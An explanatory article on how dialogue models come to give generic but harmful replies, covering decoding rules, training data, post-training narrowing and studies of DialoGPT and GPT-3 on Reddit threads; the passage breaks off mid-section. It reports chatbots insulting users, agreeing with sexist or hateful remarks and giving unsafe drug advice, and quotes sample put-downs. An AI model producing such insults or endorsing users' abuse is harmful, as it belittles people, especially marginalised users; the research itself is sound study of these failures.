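# Generic but harmful replies from dialogue models, and their effect on marginalised users

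## What a generic but harmful reply is

A dialogue model is a neural network that produces the next turn of a conversation. Examples include the social chatbots of the 2010s and today's AI assistants. Researchers noticed early on that these models tend to give generic replies, such as "I don't know", that would fit almost any message. These replies are often just dull, but they can also be harmful. The models learn from human conversations, and some of the all-purpose phrases people use online are insults, put-downs or agreement with abuse.

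*Nice Try, Kiddo* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2021) examines replies that attack the person who posted instead of what the post said. For example, someone might reply "Nice try, kiddo" to a Twitter post about #MeToo, the movement against sexual violence. The reply is generic because someone could write it without reading the post, and it would fit equally well under a complaint about bus fares. It contains no swear words, so a filter that looks for them would let it through. But it still belittles the person who posted, because "nice try" treats the post as a failed trick and "kiddo" treats its author as a child.

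DialoGPT, a dialogue model that Microsoft built from Reddit discussions in 2019, produces generic but harmful replies. When Sheng and colleagues gave it a post pointing out that women activists had been organising well before #MeToo, it generated a question about whether the writer was trying to be "an alt troll or something". They connected such replies to the older observation that dialogue models often fall back on "I don't know". They warned that a model that falls back on generic insults can amplify the harm that marginalised groups already face. People in these groups have less social power, and often meet more abuse, because of race, gender, sexuality, disability, language or class. Assessing that warning requires knowing how a model generates a reply and being careful about what "amplify" means.

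### How a model arrives at a reply

A dialogue model learns from pairs of messages and replies, which developers have to extract from whatever conversation they can find. In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) followed each chain of Reddit comments from the opening post to the last answer. Film subtitles are a rougher source because the files do not record who is speaking. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) treated every subtitle line as one speaker's full turn and the next line as the reply, knowing that some pairs would join lines from different scenes.

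From the pairs the model learns to put a probability on each possible next word, given the message and the words of the reply so far. (Strictly the units are tokens, which may be pieces of words.) The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

p(reply | message) = p(word 1 | message) × p(word 2 | message, word 1) × p(word 3 | message, words 1 and 2) × …

A language model sometimes gives one next word nearly all the probability. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), "Paris" gets 0.92 after "The capital of France is". This seldom happens in conversation, because a remark usually has many acceptable replies and the probability spreads among them.

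The model outputs a list of probabilities, and a decoding rule turns that list into words. Because the model and the rule are separate, Microsoft could release the trained DialoGPT model while withholding the code that generated replies from it. Zhang and colleagues attributed this decision to occasional toxic outputs.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the rule matters. Suppose a model has three candidates for the first word of a reply: "I" with probability 0.5, "Nice" with 0.3 and "You" with 0.2. The most likely next word is "don't" (0.4) after "I" and "try" (0.9) after "Nice".

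Greedy decoding takes the most likely word at every step. It picks "I", then "don't", and the pair has a joint probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. It never checks whether a less likely first word would have led to a more probable sequence.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial replies, extends each by a word, and retains those with the highest joint probability. If it keeps two, it retains both "I" and "Nice" after the first step, and after the second it prefers "Nice try", which has a joint probability of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Set phrases do well under beam search because, once such a phrase has begun, the remaining words barely lower its joint probability. Longer replies score lower because more numbers below one are multiplied together, so developers usually adjust the score for length.

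Greedy decoding and beam search are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). That suits translation, where the source sentence largely determines the answer. In open conversation, however, the highest-scoring text tends to be flat and repetitive. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) attributes this problem to the search for maximum probability itself.

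The alternative is to draw words at random in proportion to their probabilities. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, pictures a line of length one, cut into pieces as long as each word is probable, and a dart that lands anywhere on it with equal chance. "I" owns half the line and wins half the time. The difficulty is the enormous number of very unlikely words, which together own enough of the line that a long reply will almost certainly hit one of them and go off course. So developers trim the line before they throw the dart:

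- Top-k sampling keeps only the k likeliest words and stretches their pieces to fill the gap. With k set to 2, "You" disappears, "I" rises to 0.625 and "Nice" to 0.375. Sheng and colleagues used this rule with k set to 40.
- Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, all three opening words stay in play. After "Nice", the group shrinks to "try" alone, and the phrase completes itself.
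- Temperature changes the lengths of the pieces without removing any. At a temperature of 0.5 the rule squares each probability and rescales, so "I" grows from 0.5 to about 0.66 and "Nice" drops from 0.3 to about 0.24. Temperatures above one even the pieces out.

In top-k sampling, k is hard to set. Holtzman and colleagues note that a small k risks bland, generic text when many words would be reasonable, while a large k lets in unsuitable words when few would be. Rescaling the probabilities then makes those unsuitable words more likely than they were in the model's original distribution. Top-p sampling avoids some of this by adjusting the number of candidate words at each step. According to Aboulalaâ, top-p is now the default in the conversational systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, generally together with a temperature setting, and developers of such systems have largely abandoned beam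 search.

In the invented example, greedy decoding never produces "Nice try", beam search with a width of 2 always does, and top-k sampling with k = 2 opens with "Nice" somewhat more than a third of the time. The model is the same in all three cases, so any count of how often a model insults people applies only to the decoding rule used.

Training data matters at least as much, and early chatbots were trained on different data from present assistants. According to *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021), developers usually trained the early chatbots on large amounts of freely available conversation, from Twitter, Reddit or film subtitles. They wanted a bot that could chat engagingly about anything. Some then fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples.

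Developers of present assistants start from much broader text, rely heavily on fine-tuning, and add preference training, which pushes the model towards replies that human or automated raters prefer. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, an early system of this type. People tried to provoke Sparrow into breaking a general rule against harm and judged whether they had succeeded, and two further raters then independently judged the same dialogues. An assistant's default replies thus partly reflect raters' preferences as well as the habits of people online. Its stock reply may be a refusal to do what the user asked, rather than an insult like DialoGPT's.

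### Generic replies, stock phrases and ad hominems

A generic reply would fit a very wide range of messages. Li and colleagues describe "safe, commonplace responses" that models give whatever the input. Zhang and colleagues in effect test how generic a reply is by how well one could guess the message from the reply alone. "My name is Robert" suggests a question about names. "I don't know" could follow thousands of different messages, so it doesn't suggest any particular one. "Nice try, kiddo" is almost as generic, though it implies that the other person asserted or attempted something.

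A stock phrase is a short wording that recurs across many replies with little change. Stock phrases and generic replies overlap, but they are not the same. "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue" are two stock phrases but a single generic reply, so a model that alternated between them would vary only its wording. The stock phrase "you're being a" opens replies of quite different force, from "you're being a hypocrite" to "you're being a little too critical".

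An ad hominem is a reply that attacks the person who spoke instead of what they said. Logic textbooks treat it as a fallacy, but Sheng and colleagues wanted a definition that would work for casual exchanges, where often nobody is arguing. Their instructions to the people who labelled replies are therefore broad. They cover attacks on a person's intelligence ("Reading comprehension is your friend"), condescension ("little buddy", "Again, how old are you?"), vulgar insults, name-calling, and accusations of ignorance, trolling, lying or bias. Even "You forgot an apostrophe" counts, because it criticises the writer's mistake and ignores their point. A list of forbidden words can't reliably identify replies this varied, and Sheng and colleagues accept that no word or phrase always marks an ad hominem.

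A generic ad hominem, such as "You're a troll", attacks whoever receives it, whatever they posted. A model can therefore use it as a default and produce it fluently even with a poor grasp of the message. Many ad hominems are not generic. One person in their data wrote "Your all welcome to join in on the #blm movement!" and got the answer "You mean 'you're'", a put-down that fits only a post with that spelling mistake. Other replies are attacks only in certain contexts. "People who promote veganism are so arrogant" is a personal attack on someone who has just recommended veganism, but merely an unkind generalisation to someone who has said they do not understand it.

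### Producing harm and going along with it

Insults are one way a reply can do harm. Dinan and colleagues classify the safety failures of conversational systems by the system's role in the exchange, and name two of the categories after well-known chatbots.

In the instigator effect, or Tay effect, the system itself produces the harmful content. Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay in March 2016 and soon shut it down because it was producing offensive language, including a wish that feminists would burn in hell. DialoGPT's "alt troll" reply is a milder case of the same failure.

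In the yea-sayer effect, or ELIZA effect, the harmful content comes from the user, and the system agrees with it or otherwise responds badly. ELIZA was Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, which matched patterns in what users typed and repeated their own phrases back to them. Dinan and colleagues give the example of Zo, a later Microsoft chatbot, which answered "Heck women:(" when a tester told it that women exaggerate problems they have at work.

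A system can also give unsafe guidance where safety is at stake, which is called the impostor effect. In one example, a person tells Apple's Siri that they are taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and asks how many drinks they can have that night. Siri sets an alarm for ten o'clock, and the person concludes that it is safe to drink until then. This is a failure of competence more than hostility, but it too can arise from an answer that only appears to fit the question.

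The distinction between the instigator and the yea-sayer matters for detecting these failures. A reader can usually recognise "You're a troll" as an insult from the reply alone, although Dinan and colleagues also count a bot that announced the death of Santa Claus, which is harmful only if a child is listening. "I agree with you!" contains nothing objectionable, so a check of the reply alone would always approve it, even when the user has just written something hateful.

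Generic replies are highly prone to this second danger, because a reply that fits any message also fits abusive ones. Agreement is perhaps the clearest case, but an evasive reply can fail in the same way. The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) restates the category to include systems that reply unsatisfactorily to negative content without quite agreeing with it. By that definition, a bland "OK" after a racist remark may count. Dinan and colleagues acknowledge that the severity depends partly on local norms about what silence or politeness implies.

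### Two meanings of "amplify"

Dinan and colleagues write that models can amplify the derogatory associations in their training data. Sheng and colleagues write that generic insults can amplify existing harms for marginalised populations. Both use the word "amplify", but they make different claims, and treating the two as one causes a good deal of confusion.

Statistical amplification means that a model produces a harmful pattern more often than its training data or comparable humans do. For example, if 2 in every 100 human replies in the data are insults, and the model answers similar messages with an insult 5 times in 100, it has amplified the pattern. Checking this requires counting insults in both the human and the model replies, using the same definition of an insult and the same sort of messages.

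The claim of unequal burden is that the same harmful reply does more harm to people who are already targets of abuse or disbelief. A man who jokes online about working from home may well shrug off "Nice try, kiddo", but a woman who has written about being harassed, and whom others have already declined to believe, receives it as one more dismissal. Sheng and colleagues draw on Audrey Yap's argument that a personal attack can lower someone's credibility even when the audience knows it is irrelevant, and that prejudice gives some people less credibility to lose. Establishing unequal burden requires evidence about the people who receive these replies, not just a count of the replies.

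Either claim can be true without the other. If a model insults people no more often than Reddit users do, it does not amplify insults in the statistical sense, but its insults may still hurt some recipients more than others. A model might also double the rate of silly remarks about usernames without burdening any particular group.

A model may also insult people more under some topics than under others, which is easy to mistake for both of the cases above. To look for this, Sheng and colleagues compared replies to Twitter posts on four topics. A difference between topics measures exposure, meaning how many insults people receive when they write about each one. Exposure matters in its own right, but if human replies differ between topics by just as much, the model has only reproduced the difference. Counting insults also doesn't measure how much each one harms the person who reads it.

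## Why training favours replies that fit any message

ELIZA, an early chatbot that repeated users' phrases back to them, gave generic replies because its programmer wrote them in. According to Jiwei Li's dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), the program searched each message for a keyword, and if it found none, it gave a stock answer or copied a sentence from earlier in the conversation. Later neural models had no such rule, yet they produced "I don't know" far more often than the people in their training data did.

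Li and colleagues showed the pattern by listing a model's candidate replies in ranked order. They trained a network on 20 million pairs of film subtitles, then asked it simple questions, using a beam search that kept 200 partial replies at once. The scores below are average log-probabilities per word, so a score closer to zero means a more probable reply.

| Message | Top-ranked reply | A more specific reply, lower down |
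|---|---|---|
| "What are you doing?" | "I don't know." (−0.86) | "I'm going home." (−1.09) |
| "What is your name?" | "I don't know." (−0.91) | "My name is Robert." (−1.55) |
| "How old are you?" | "I don't know." (−0.79) | "Twenty-five." (−1.64) |

If the logarithms are natural, a score of −0.91 means that the words of the reply had a typical probability of about 0.40 each, compared with about 0.21 for "My name is Robert".

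Some of the candidate replies to "What are you doing?" are rude as well as dull. "Get out of the way" is listed fourth, after "I don't know", "I don't know!" and "Nothing". It has the same score as "Get out of here", "I'm going home" and "Oh my god!", so the order among these four means little. Li and colleagues offered the list as evidence of blandness, but it shows that a hostile default had already appeared in one of the earliest studies of the problem. Like "I don't know", "Get out of the way" ranks high because a film character can say it after almost any line. It is more rude than insulting, and it would probably not count as an ad hominem, since it contains no comment on the other person.

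### Many good answers, each of them rare

Li and colleagues found "I don't know" in 0.45% of the subtitle sentences used for training, or about one in 220, which they considered high for such varied material. Four stock strings made up 32% of everything the model generated. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, since only two of the four strings contain "I don't know" (another is "Oh my god"). But the gap is so wide that the model almost certainly produced bland replies more often than they occurred in its training data.

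Dialogue models favour generic replies mostly because the probability of a specific reply is divided among many wordings. Suppose a hundred people answer the question "What did you do today?" Four of them say "Not much", and the other ninety-six describe their day, each in different words, so each specific answer has a share of only 1%. A system that must output the single most probable reply will say "Not much" every time, even if it has estimated perfectly that only 4% of people say it.

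*Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering* (2019) measures this spread as entropy, which is high when a message has many different replies in the data. "What did you do today?" has high entropy and "What color is the sky?" has low entropy. In DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, 60,000 of the 72,000 distinct messages had just one reply, which gives a model a clear target. Messages with several replies push the model towards a kind of average of them. The proposed remedy was to remove the highest-entropy message-reply pairs from the training data.

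Training penalises a model for giving low probability to the reply that actually came next. *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023) points out that this encourages the model to avoid mistakes, and a bland remark is seldom a mistake. The effect is stronger when the model can extract little from a message, because its best remaining guide is how common each reply is overall, and generic phrases are the most common. The samples that Li and colleagues printed fit this account. The reply to "How are you doing?" was "I'm good, thanks", while the reply to a line about someone's scheme to crash "x-net" was "I don't know what you are talking about".

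*Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) describes the fault as an asymmetry. The model scores how likely the reply is given the message, but not how likely the message is given the reply. A reply such as "I don't know" is therefore not penalised for being unspecific to the question.

*Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (2020) suggests that generic replies are less inevitable than early results implied. For each message, its test compared the probability of "I don't know" with that of the reply a person had given. In reasonable baseline models, "I don't know" was more probable most of the time, but better training settings cut that to under 5%. Poor tuning therefore caused some of the dullness of early chatbots. The test is lenient, though, because it used replies from the model's training data, and a model may learn those well but still answer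 new messages with "I don't know".

### Subtracting what would be likely anyway

Li and colleagues proposed a correction that rewards a reply for its connection to the message. Call the message S and the reply T. The ordinary rule picks the T with the highest log p(T|S), the log-probability of the reply given the message. Their alternative begins from mutual information, which compares how often S and T occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

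log [ p(S, T) / ( p(S) × p(T) ) ]

The joint probability p(S, T) equals p(T|S) × p(S), so p(S) cancels and leaves

log p(T|S) − log p(T)

The new term, p(T), is the probability of the reply when nothing is known about the message. Subtracting all of it can be too harsh, so Li and colleagues added a weight, λ, that sets the strength of the penalty:

score = log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

With λ at 0 this is the ordinary rule, and with λ at 1 it is the full mutual information.

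An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Someone writes "I went to the #MeToo march today." The generic reply "I don't know" has a probability of 0.04 given this message and 0.03 overall. The specific reply "Was the one in town busy?" has a probability of 0.005 given the message and 0.00005 overall. Under the ordinary rule the generic reply wins easily, since it is eight times as probable. With λ at 0.5 and natural logarithms, the scores are:

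- "I don't know": ln 0.04 − 0.5 × ln 0.03 = −3.22 + 1.75 = −1.47
- "Was the one in town busy?": ln 0.005 − 0.5 × ln 0.00005 = −5.30 + 4.95 = −0.35

The system picks the reply with the higher score, so it now asks about the march. The message made that reply a hundred times more likely than usual, but made the generic one only a third more likely. With these numbers, a penalty strength (λ) below about 0.33 would still give "I don't know" the higher score.

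A third candidate, "Marching won't make anyone believe you", could have the same two probabilities as the friendly question, 0.005 and 0.00005. Its score would then also be −0.35. The correction penalises blandness but not harm, because the formula contains only the two probabilities and a cruel reply can fit a topic as closely as a kind one.

The correction has some effect on generic insults. If "You're a troll" had the same probabilities as "I don't know", its score would also drop to −1.47. A corrected system should therefore use fewer all-purpose insults, but the insults that remain will tend to fit the topic. When the topic is a marginalised group, such an insult may well be about the group, which is little better than a generic one.

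The corrected output that Li and colleagues published has the same weakness. For "What are you doing?" the first three candidates became "I've been looking for you", "I want to talk to you" and "Just making sure you're OK". The fourth was "I told you to shut up", and the fifth was still "Get out of here".

### What the correction achieved

Li and colleagues trained the model in the ordinary way and applied two versions of the new objective only when choosing a reply.

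One version subtracts the penalty word by word as the reply grows. At first this favoured ungrammatical replies, because grammatical sentences are also more probable and so were penalised more. Li and colleagues therefore penalised only the first few words. Those words largely determine the rest of the sentence, and the ungrammatical stretches tended to come later.

The other version uses Bayes' rule to rewrite the score as

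(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T)

The rewriting also produces a term in p(S), which can be ignored because it is the same for every candidate reply. A second model, trained to predict messages from replies, supplies p(S|T). Because this model can score only finished replies, the system first generates a long list of candidates in the ordinary way and then reorders it. Reordering cannot help much if every candidate is bland.

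Li and colleagues measured diversity by dividing the number of different words in the output by the total number of words, and they calculated an equivalent figure for pairs of adjacent words. On subtitles, the word-by-word penalty raised diversity from 0.56% to 1.84% for single words and from 1.4% to 6.6% for pairs. On Twitter conversations, reordering worked better, raising diversity from 2.3% to 5.1% for single words and from 10.7% to 27.0% for pairs.

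Human judges saw a smaller difference. Five of them compared each pair of replies to 1,000 Twitter messages, and the reordered replies beat the uncorrected ones by an average of 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.14. The judges' instructions to prefer replies more specific to the message also favoured the correction. An older system built on machine translation used a more varied vocabulary than any of the neural models, but the judges liked it less. Counting different words is therefore only a rough measure of a reply's quality, and it does not measure kindness. DialoGPT's developers later filtered bland replies out of the data before training.

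### What sampling changes

Drawing replies at random would also have increased variety. Li and colleagues rejected this because they thought it better to find the right objective than to add noise to the wrong one. Developers of conversational systems have since mostly chosen to draw replies at random.

Sampling removes the worst of the problem. In the #MeToo example, "I don't know" would appear in about 4 replies out of 100 instead of all of them. Each wording of a specific reply is less likely than "I don't know", but together these wordings hold most of the probability. Sampling therefore usually produces one of them.

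The generic reply is still the most frequent single reply, eight times as common as the question about the march. If training has given it too much probability, sampling faithfully reproduces the excess. The usual ways of trimming the distribution also help it, since they cut the rare words with which many specific replies begin. A low temperature widens the lead further. Applied to whole replies, a temperature of 0.5 would turn eight to one into sixty-four to one. (Developers apply it word by word, so the real figure varies.)

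Sampling can also produce rare insults. If an insult had a probability of 0.005, a system that samples would produce it about once in 200 replies, or about 5,000 times over a million such messages. A system that always picks the top reply would never produce it as long as another reply scored higher.

### Preference training narrows the range again

The output of the base models behind today's assistants can be quite varied, but much of that variety disappears in post-training, the fine-tuning and preference training that turn a base model into an assistant. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a post-trained model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one each time: the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged.

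Zhang, Yu and colleagues attribute conventional replies partly to what they call typicality bias among raters. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters choose replies partly on that basis, preference training will push the model towards conventional text even when that text is no better in other ways.

They tested for it in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for how correct and how helpful each reply is. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal marks for correctness, and checked whether raters found the more predictable reply more helpful. "Predictable" here means probable according to a base model. Their equation for the raters' reward is

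reward = true usefulness + α × log(base probability) + noise

An α of zero would mean no bias. The estimates were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07. Raters fairly clearly favour predictable text, but it is less clear whether this preference is a bias. Two equally correct replies can differ in how easy they are to follow, and a rater who prefers the plainer one may be responding to something useful.

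The consequences for the model are the same in either case. Preference training raises the expected reward while a penalty, of strength β, keeps the model close to its base. For replies that are equally useful, the mathematics in *Verbalized Sampling* gives

new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than one, which sharpens the distribution. If α and β are equal, γ is 2 and the formula squares every probability. A reply that was eight times as likely as another becomes sixty-four times as likely, as it would at a temperature of 0.5. Unlike a temperature setting, however, this sharpening is part of the model, so the decoding rule is applied to a distribution that is already sharpened.

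This derivation covers only ties. Typicality bias can therefore explain why one acceptable reply crowds out the others, but not why insults would become the default, since raters would normally mark an insult well below a civil reply. If anything, sharpening should make a rare insult rarer, because it reduces the probability of replies that were already unlikely.

Replacing human raters with models does not obviously solve the problem. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports evidence that model judges also prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. It tracked judges through the stages of their training and found that post-training made a model's writing more predictable but barely changed which text it preferred.

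Researchers disagree about which stage of training most reduces the variety of a model's replies. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that places the loss in preference training. Liu found that after alignment, between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, each drew answers with a single meaning. Other researchers find a large loss already in supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns to imitate example replies. Training can narrow opinions as well as phrasing. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reviews evidence that common alignment methods concentrate a model on one viewpoint instead of reproducing the range in its training data.

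Language models' output need not be narrow. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measured how often two answers to the same survey question coincide. Before fine-tuning, answers from three of the four models coincided 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's. After enough fine-tuning on human answers, all four models came close to the human rate. On programming tasks, some models were initially more uniform than humans and others more varied.

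### The dispute over how alike the replies are

The best-known evidence that assistants repeat themselves and one another comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected 26,000 open-ended requests that real users had sent to chatbots and chose 100 for close study. More than 70 models answered each request 50 times, with sampling settings meant to allow variety (top-p 0.9, temperature 1).

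The researchers compared the answers by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculating how closely the lists matched. Unrelated answers score near 0 and identical ones score 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

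Such scores measure how similar replies are, not how harmful, so fifty copies of a kind reply would score the same as fifty copies of an insult. Jiang and colleagues raise the concern that convergence on dominant cultural expressions could crowd out marginalised perspectives, but they did not measure this effect.

They also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. Reward models, which stand in for human raters during preference training, agreed less with people when the answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed. This could also narrow the range of replies, because if a reward model scores one of several equally good replies above the rest, training will favour that reply.

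In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They first re-examined the most famous example, in which 25 models asked for a metaphor about time seemed to offer only two ideas, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They gathered 750 such metaphors from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in 13.6%, less often than sculptors or pickpockets. In answers that the original team shared with them, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The answers had one dominant idea and many rare alternatives, and time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

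The more serious objection is that Jiang and colleagues used too low a baseline. They compared their scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that, because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8.

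Part of the effect remained, as the original answers exceeded a similarity of 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. The pattern also persisted in the newer models, which had an average similarity of 0.805 among their own answers. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the two groups of metaphors as prominent regions in a two-dimensional picture, and calls the unrelated answers a reference for scale, not a matched baseline.

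Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. "Time is a river" is an ancient human metaphor, and people might use it just as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but they did not use the "human" answers because they suspected that most came from language models. Four in five of the models' answers did use the same image, but without a human comparison nobody can say whether the models have narrowed human expression or copied an existing habit.

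### Collapse onto a single option

When a model is asked to choose at random, the instructions define the correct distribution, so no human baseline is needed. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (July 2026), Jang, Kim and Lee asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to pick a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of attempts. When asked to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it always answered A, although it could state the correct proportions when asked. GPT-4o is an old model, but five other families of models fine-tuned to follow instructions also picked particular numbers disproportionately often.

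Jang and colleagues traced where the failure arises in OLMo-2, a model whose developers have released every stage of its training. They measured how far the distribution of its answers was from the one they had requested, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The base model already scored 0.236, and each stage of post-training made the mismatch worse. Supervised fine-tuning raised the score to 0.321, preference training to 0.411, and a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to 0.442. Further training on text without instructions did not have this effect in Qwen2.5. A version trained on trillions of extra words of such text scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.540.

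Changing the decoding settings could not fix this. For some of the requested distributions, GPT-4o preferred its top option so strongly that a 70/30 split would have needed a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's maximum is 2. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a much smaller model. Given a description of a coin that should land heads once in 200 tosses, the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. Across the paper's tests, the best method that left the model unchanged removed only 19% of the error. Training aimed at the problem lowered the coin's probability of heads to 0.041.

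Choosing a number is very different from conversation, and a preference for 42 is harmless, but the finding shows a limit of sampling. With the subtitle model, sampling could recover variety that the search for the best reply had hidden. But when post-training has put nearly all the probability on one reply, sampling returns that reply to almost everyone who sends a similar message. In an assistant, it may be a stock refusal. Whether the reply is helpful, dismissive or hostile depends on the conversations and ratings used in training.

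## How insults and agreement with insults pass from training conversations into replies

Developers usually try to remove abuse from online conversations before training a dialogue model on them. DialoGPT is useful for studying what abuse gets through, because its developers listed their filters and other researchers later checked whether its replies were offensive.

### What DialoGPT's filters removed

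Zhang and colleagues took their training data from Reddit discussions between 2005 and 2017. Their routine filters removed exchanges that contained a web address, exchanges longer than 200 words, and replies that contained none of the fifty most common English words and so were probably in another language.

Two filters targeted abuse. One removed any exchange whose reply contained a phrase from a large blocklist of offensive language. The other excluded many subreddits (Reddit's separate forums) likely to contain offensive material. Another filter removed bland replies, defined as those in which 90% of the three-word sequences had occurred more than 1,000 times. These made up only about 1% of the data. Filtering left 147,116,725 exchanges containing 1.8 billion words.

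Put-downs made of ordinary words, such as "Nice try, kiddo", could pass all of these filters, and people post them even in respectable forums. The blandness filter might have caught a few stock insults by accident, such as "You're a troll", a three-word sequence that Reddit users have very probably typed more than 1,000 times. But "You're a troll with a thesaurus" would survive, because most of its sequences are rare. The filters therefore removed rude words and the most overused phrases, but left many mild insults with slightly varied wording.

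Another gap was that the blocklist applied to replies but not to the messages before them. If one person posted a slur and another answered "Exactly, I've been saying this for years", the exchange could stay in the data unless the forum was on the excluded list. A model trained on such pairs learns that friendly agreement is a likely response to a slur. Zhang and colleagues warned that DialoGPT might agree with unethical, biased or offensive statements, or disagree with ethical ones, and they gave research into these faults as a major reason for releasing it.

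Their evaluation would not have revealed the problem. Judges compared replies to 2,000 test messages and chose which was more relevant, which was more informative and which was more human-like. An insult such as "Nice try, kiddo" could do well as human-like, and agreement with a hateful comment could do well as relevant. Dinan and colleagues criticise dialogue research in general for the same reason. They say the usual scores measure whether replies are engaging or human-like but do not directly measure their effects on people.

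### Insults in ordinary words

In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined how insults and agreement with insults appear in models' replies. They built ToxiChat, a collection of 2,000 Reddit threads from May to October 2019, and had DialoGPT and GPT-3, a much larger general-purpose model from OpenAI, each add a reply to every thread. GPT-3 had not been trained specifically for conversation, so the researchers gave it a line stating that the text was a thread between several people on Reddit, and it predicted the next turn. Both models used top-p sampling with p at 0.9.

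Offensive comments are rare in a random sample, so the researchers deliberately collected more of them. Half the threads came from Reddit as a whole and half from ten forums with a record of offensive content. Each half contained 500 randomly sampled threads and 500 that ended in a comment a classifier had marked as offensive. The results therefore describe how models respond to a fairly hostile set of threads, and cannot be used to estimate how often they would offend in ordinary use.

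Five crowdworkers read each thread. They judged whether each comment was toxic, rude or disrespectful, intentionally or not, and whom it targeted. They also recorded its stance (whether it agreed with each earlier comment, disagreed, or did neither). The researchers counted a comment as offensive if at least two of the five called it offensive, and they used the same rule for agreement.

By this count, 179 of DialoGPT's 2,000 replies (9%) and 389 of GPT-3's (19%) were offensive. Reddit users were offensive more often than either model, so the models do not appear to have amplified offence in the statistical sense. This may be partly because some of their replies were incoherent, and a muddled reply is less likely to insult anyone. The workers found that about a quarter of DialoGPT's replies and an eighth of GPT-3's did not make sense in context.

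On 500 threads that ended in an offensive comment, however, the researchers' own classifier marked 29.6% of DialoGPT's replies and 41.0% of GPT-3's as offensive. It marked 29.8% of Reddit users' replies as offensive on a different set of 500 such threads. GPT-3 may have exceeded the human rate, but its replies were much longer, averaging 24 words against 13 for the Reddit users, which left more room for offensive content. The classifier was also not very reliable on text from models. On F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, it scored 0.67 for GPT-3's replies and only 0.49 for DialoGPT's. These figures are too weak to establish amplification.

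Baheti and colleagues checked the offensive replies against a list of 378 bad words, phrases and patterns. They found profanity in 66.47% of the Reddit users' offensive replies, 39.59% of GPT-3's and only 3.35% of DialoGPT's (6 of 179). A filter that used the same list would have missed DialoGPT's other 173 offensive replies.

The blocklist apparently removed the swearing, and most of the remaining offensive language contained no swear words. The comparison with GPT-3 does not isolate the effect of the filtering, because the two models also differed in size, training data and prompt. Measuring that effect would require training the same model with and without the blocklist.

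The models also differed from Reddit users in whom they offended. Reddit users' offensive replies targeted demographic groups, including women, feminists, religious people and LGBTQ people, as well as individuals such as celebrities and other users. The models' offensive replies were more often personal attacks, and their most frequent targets were individuals and women. Generic insults would be expected to target individuals, since an insult to a religion has to refer to that religion. The prominence of women is harder to interpret because the ten offensive forums included r/Braincels and r/MGTOW, both known for hostility to women, so the threads themselves may account for some of it. Sheng and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment is a better test because it compares replies across topics.

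The labels behind all these figures are uncertain. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far annotators agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It was 0.42 for offence and 0.22 for stance, and 0.32 and 0.18 for the models' replies alone. Yet any two annotators gave the same answer about 83% of the time on offence and 85% on stance.

The high percentages and low alphas are compatible because most comments neither agree nor disagree with an earlier one, so two people will often match by luck. The formula is

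alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

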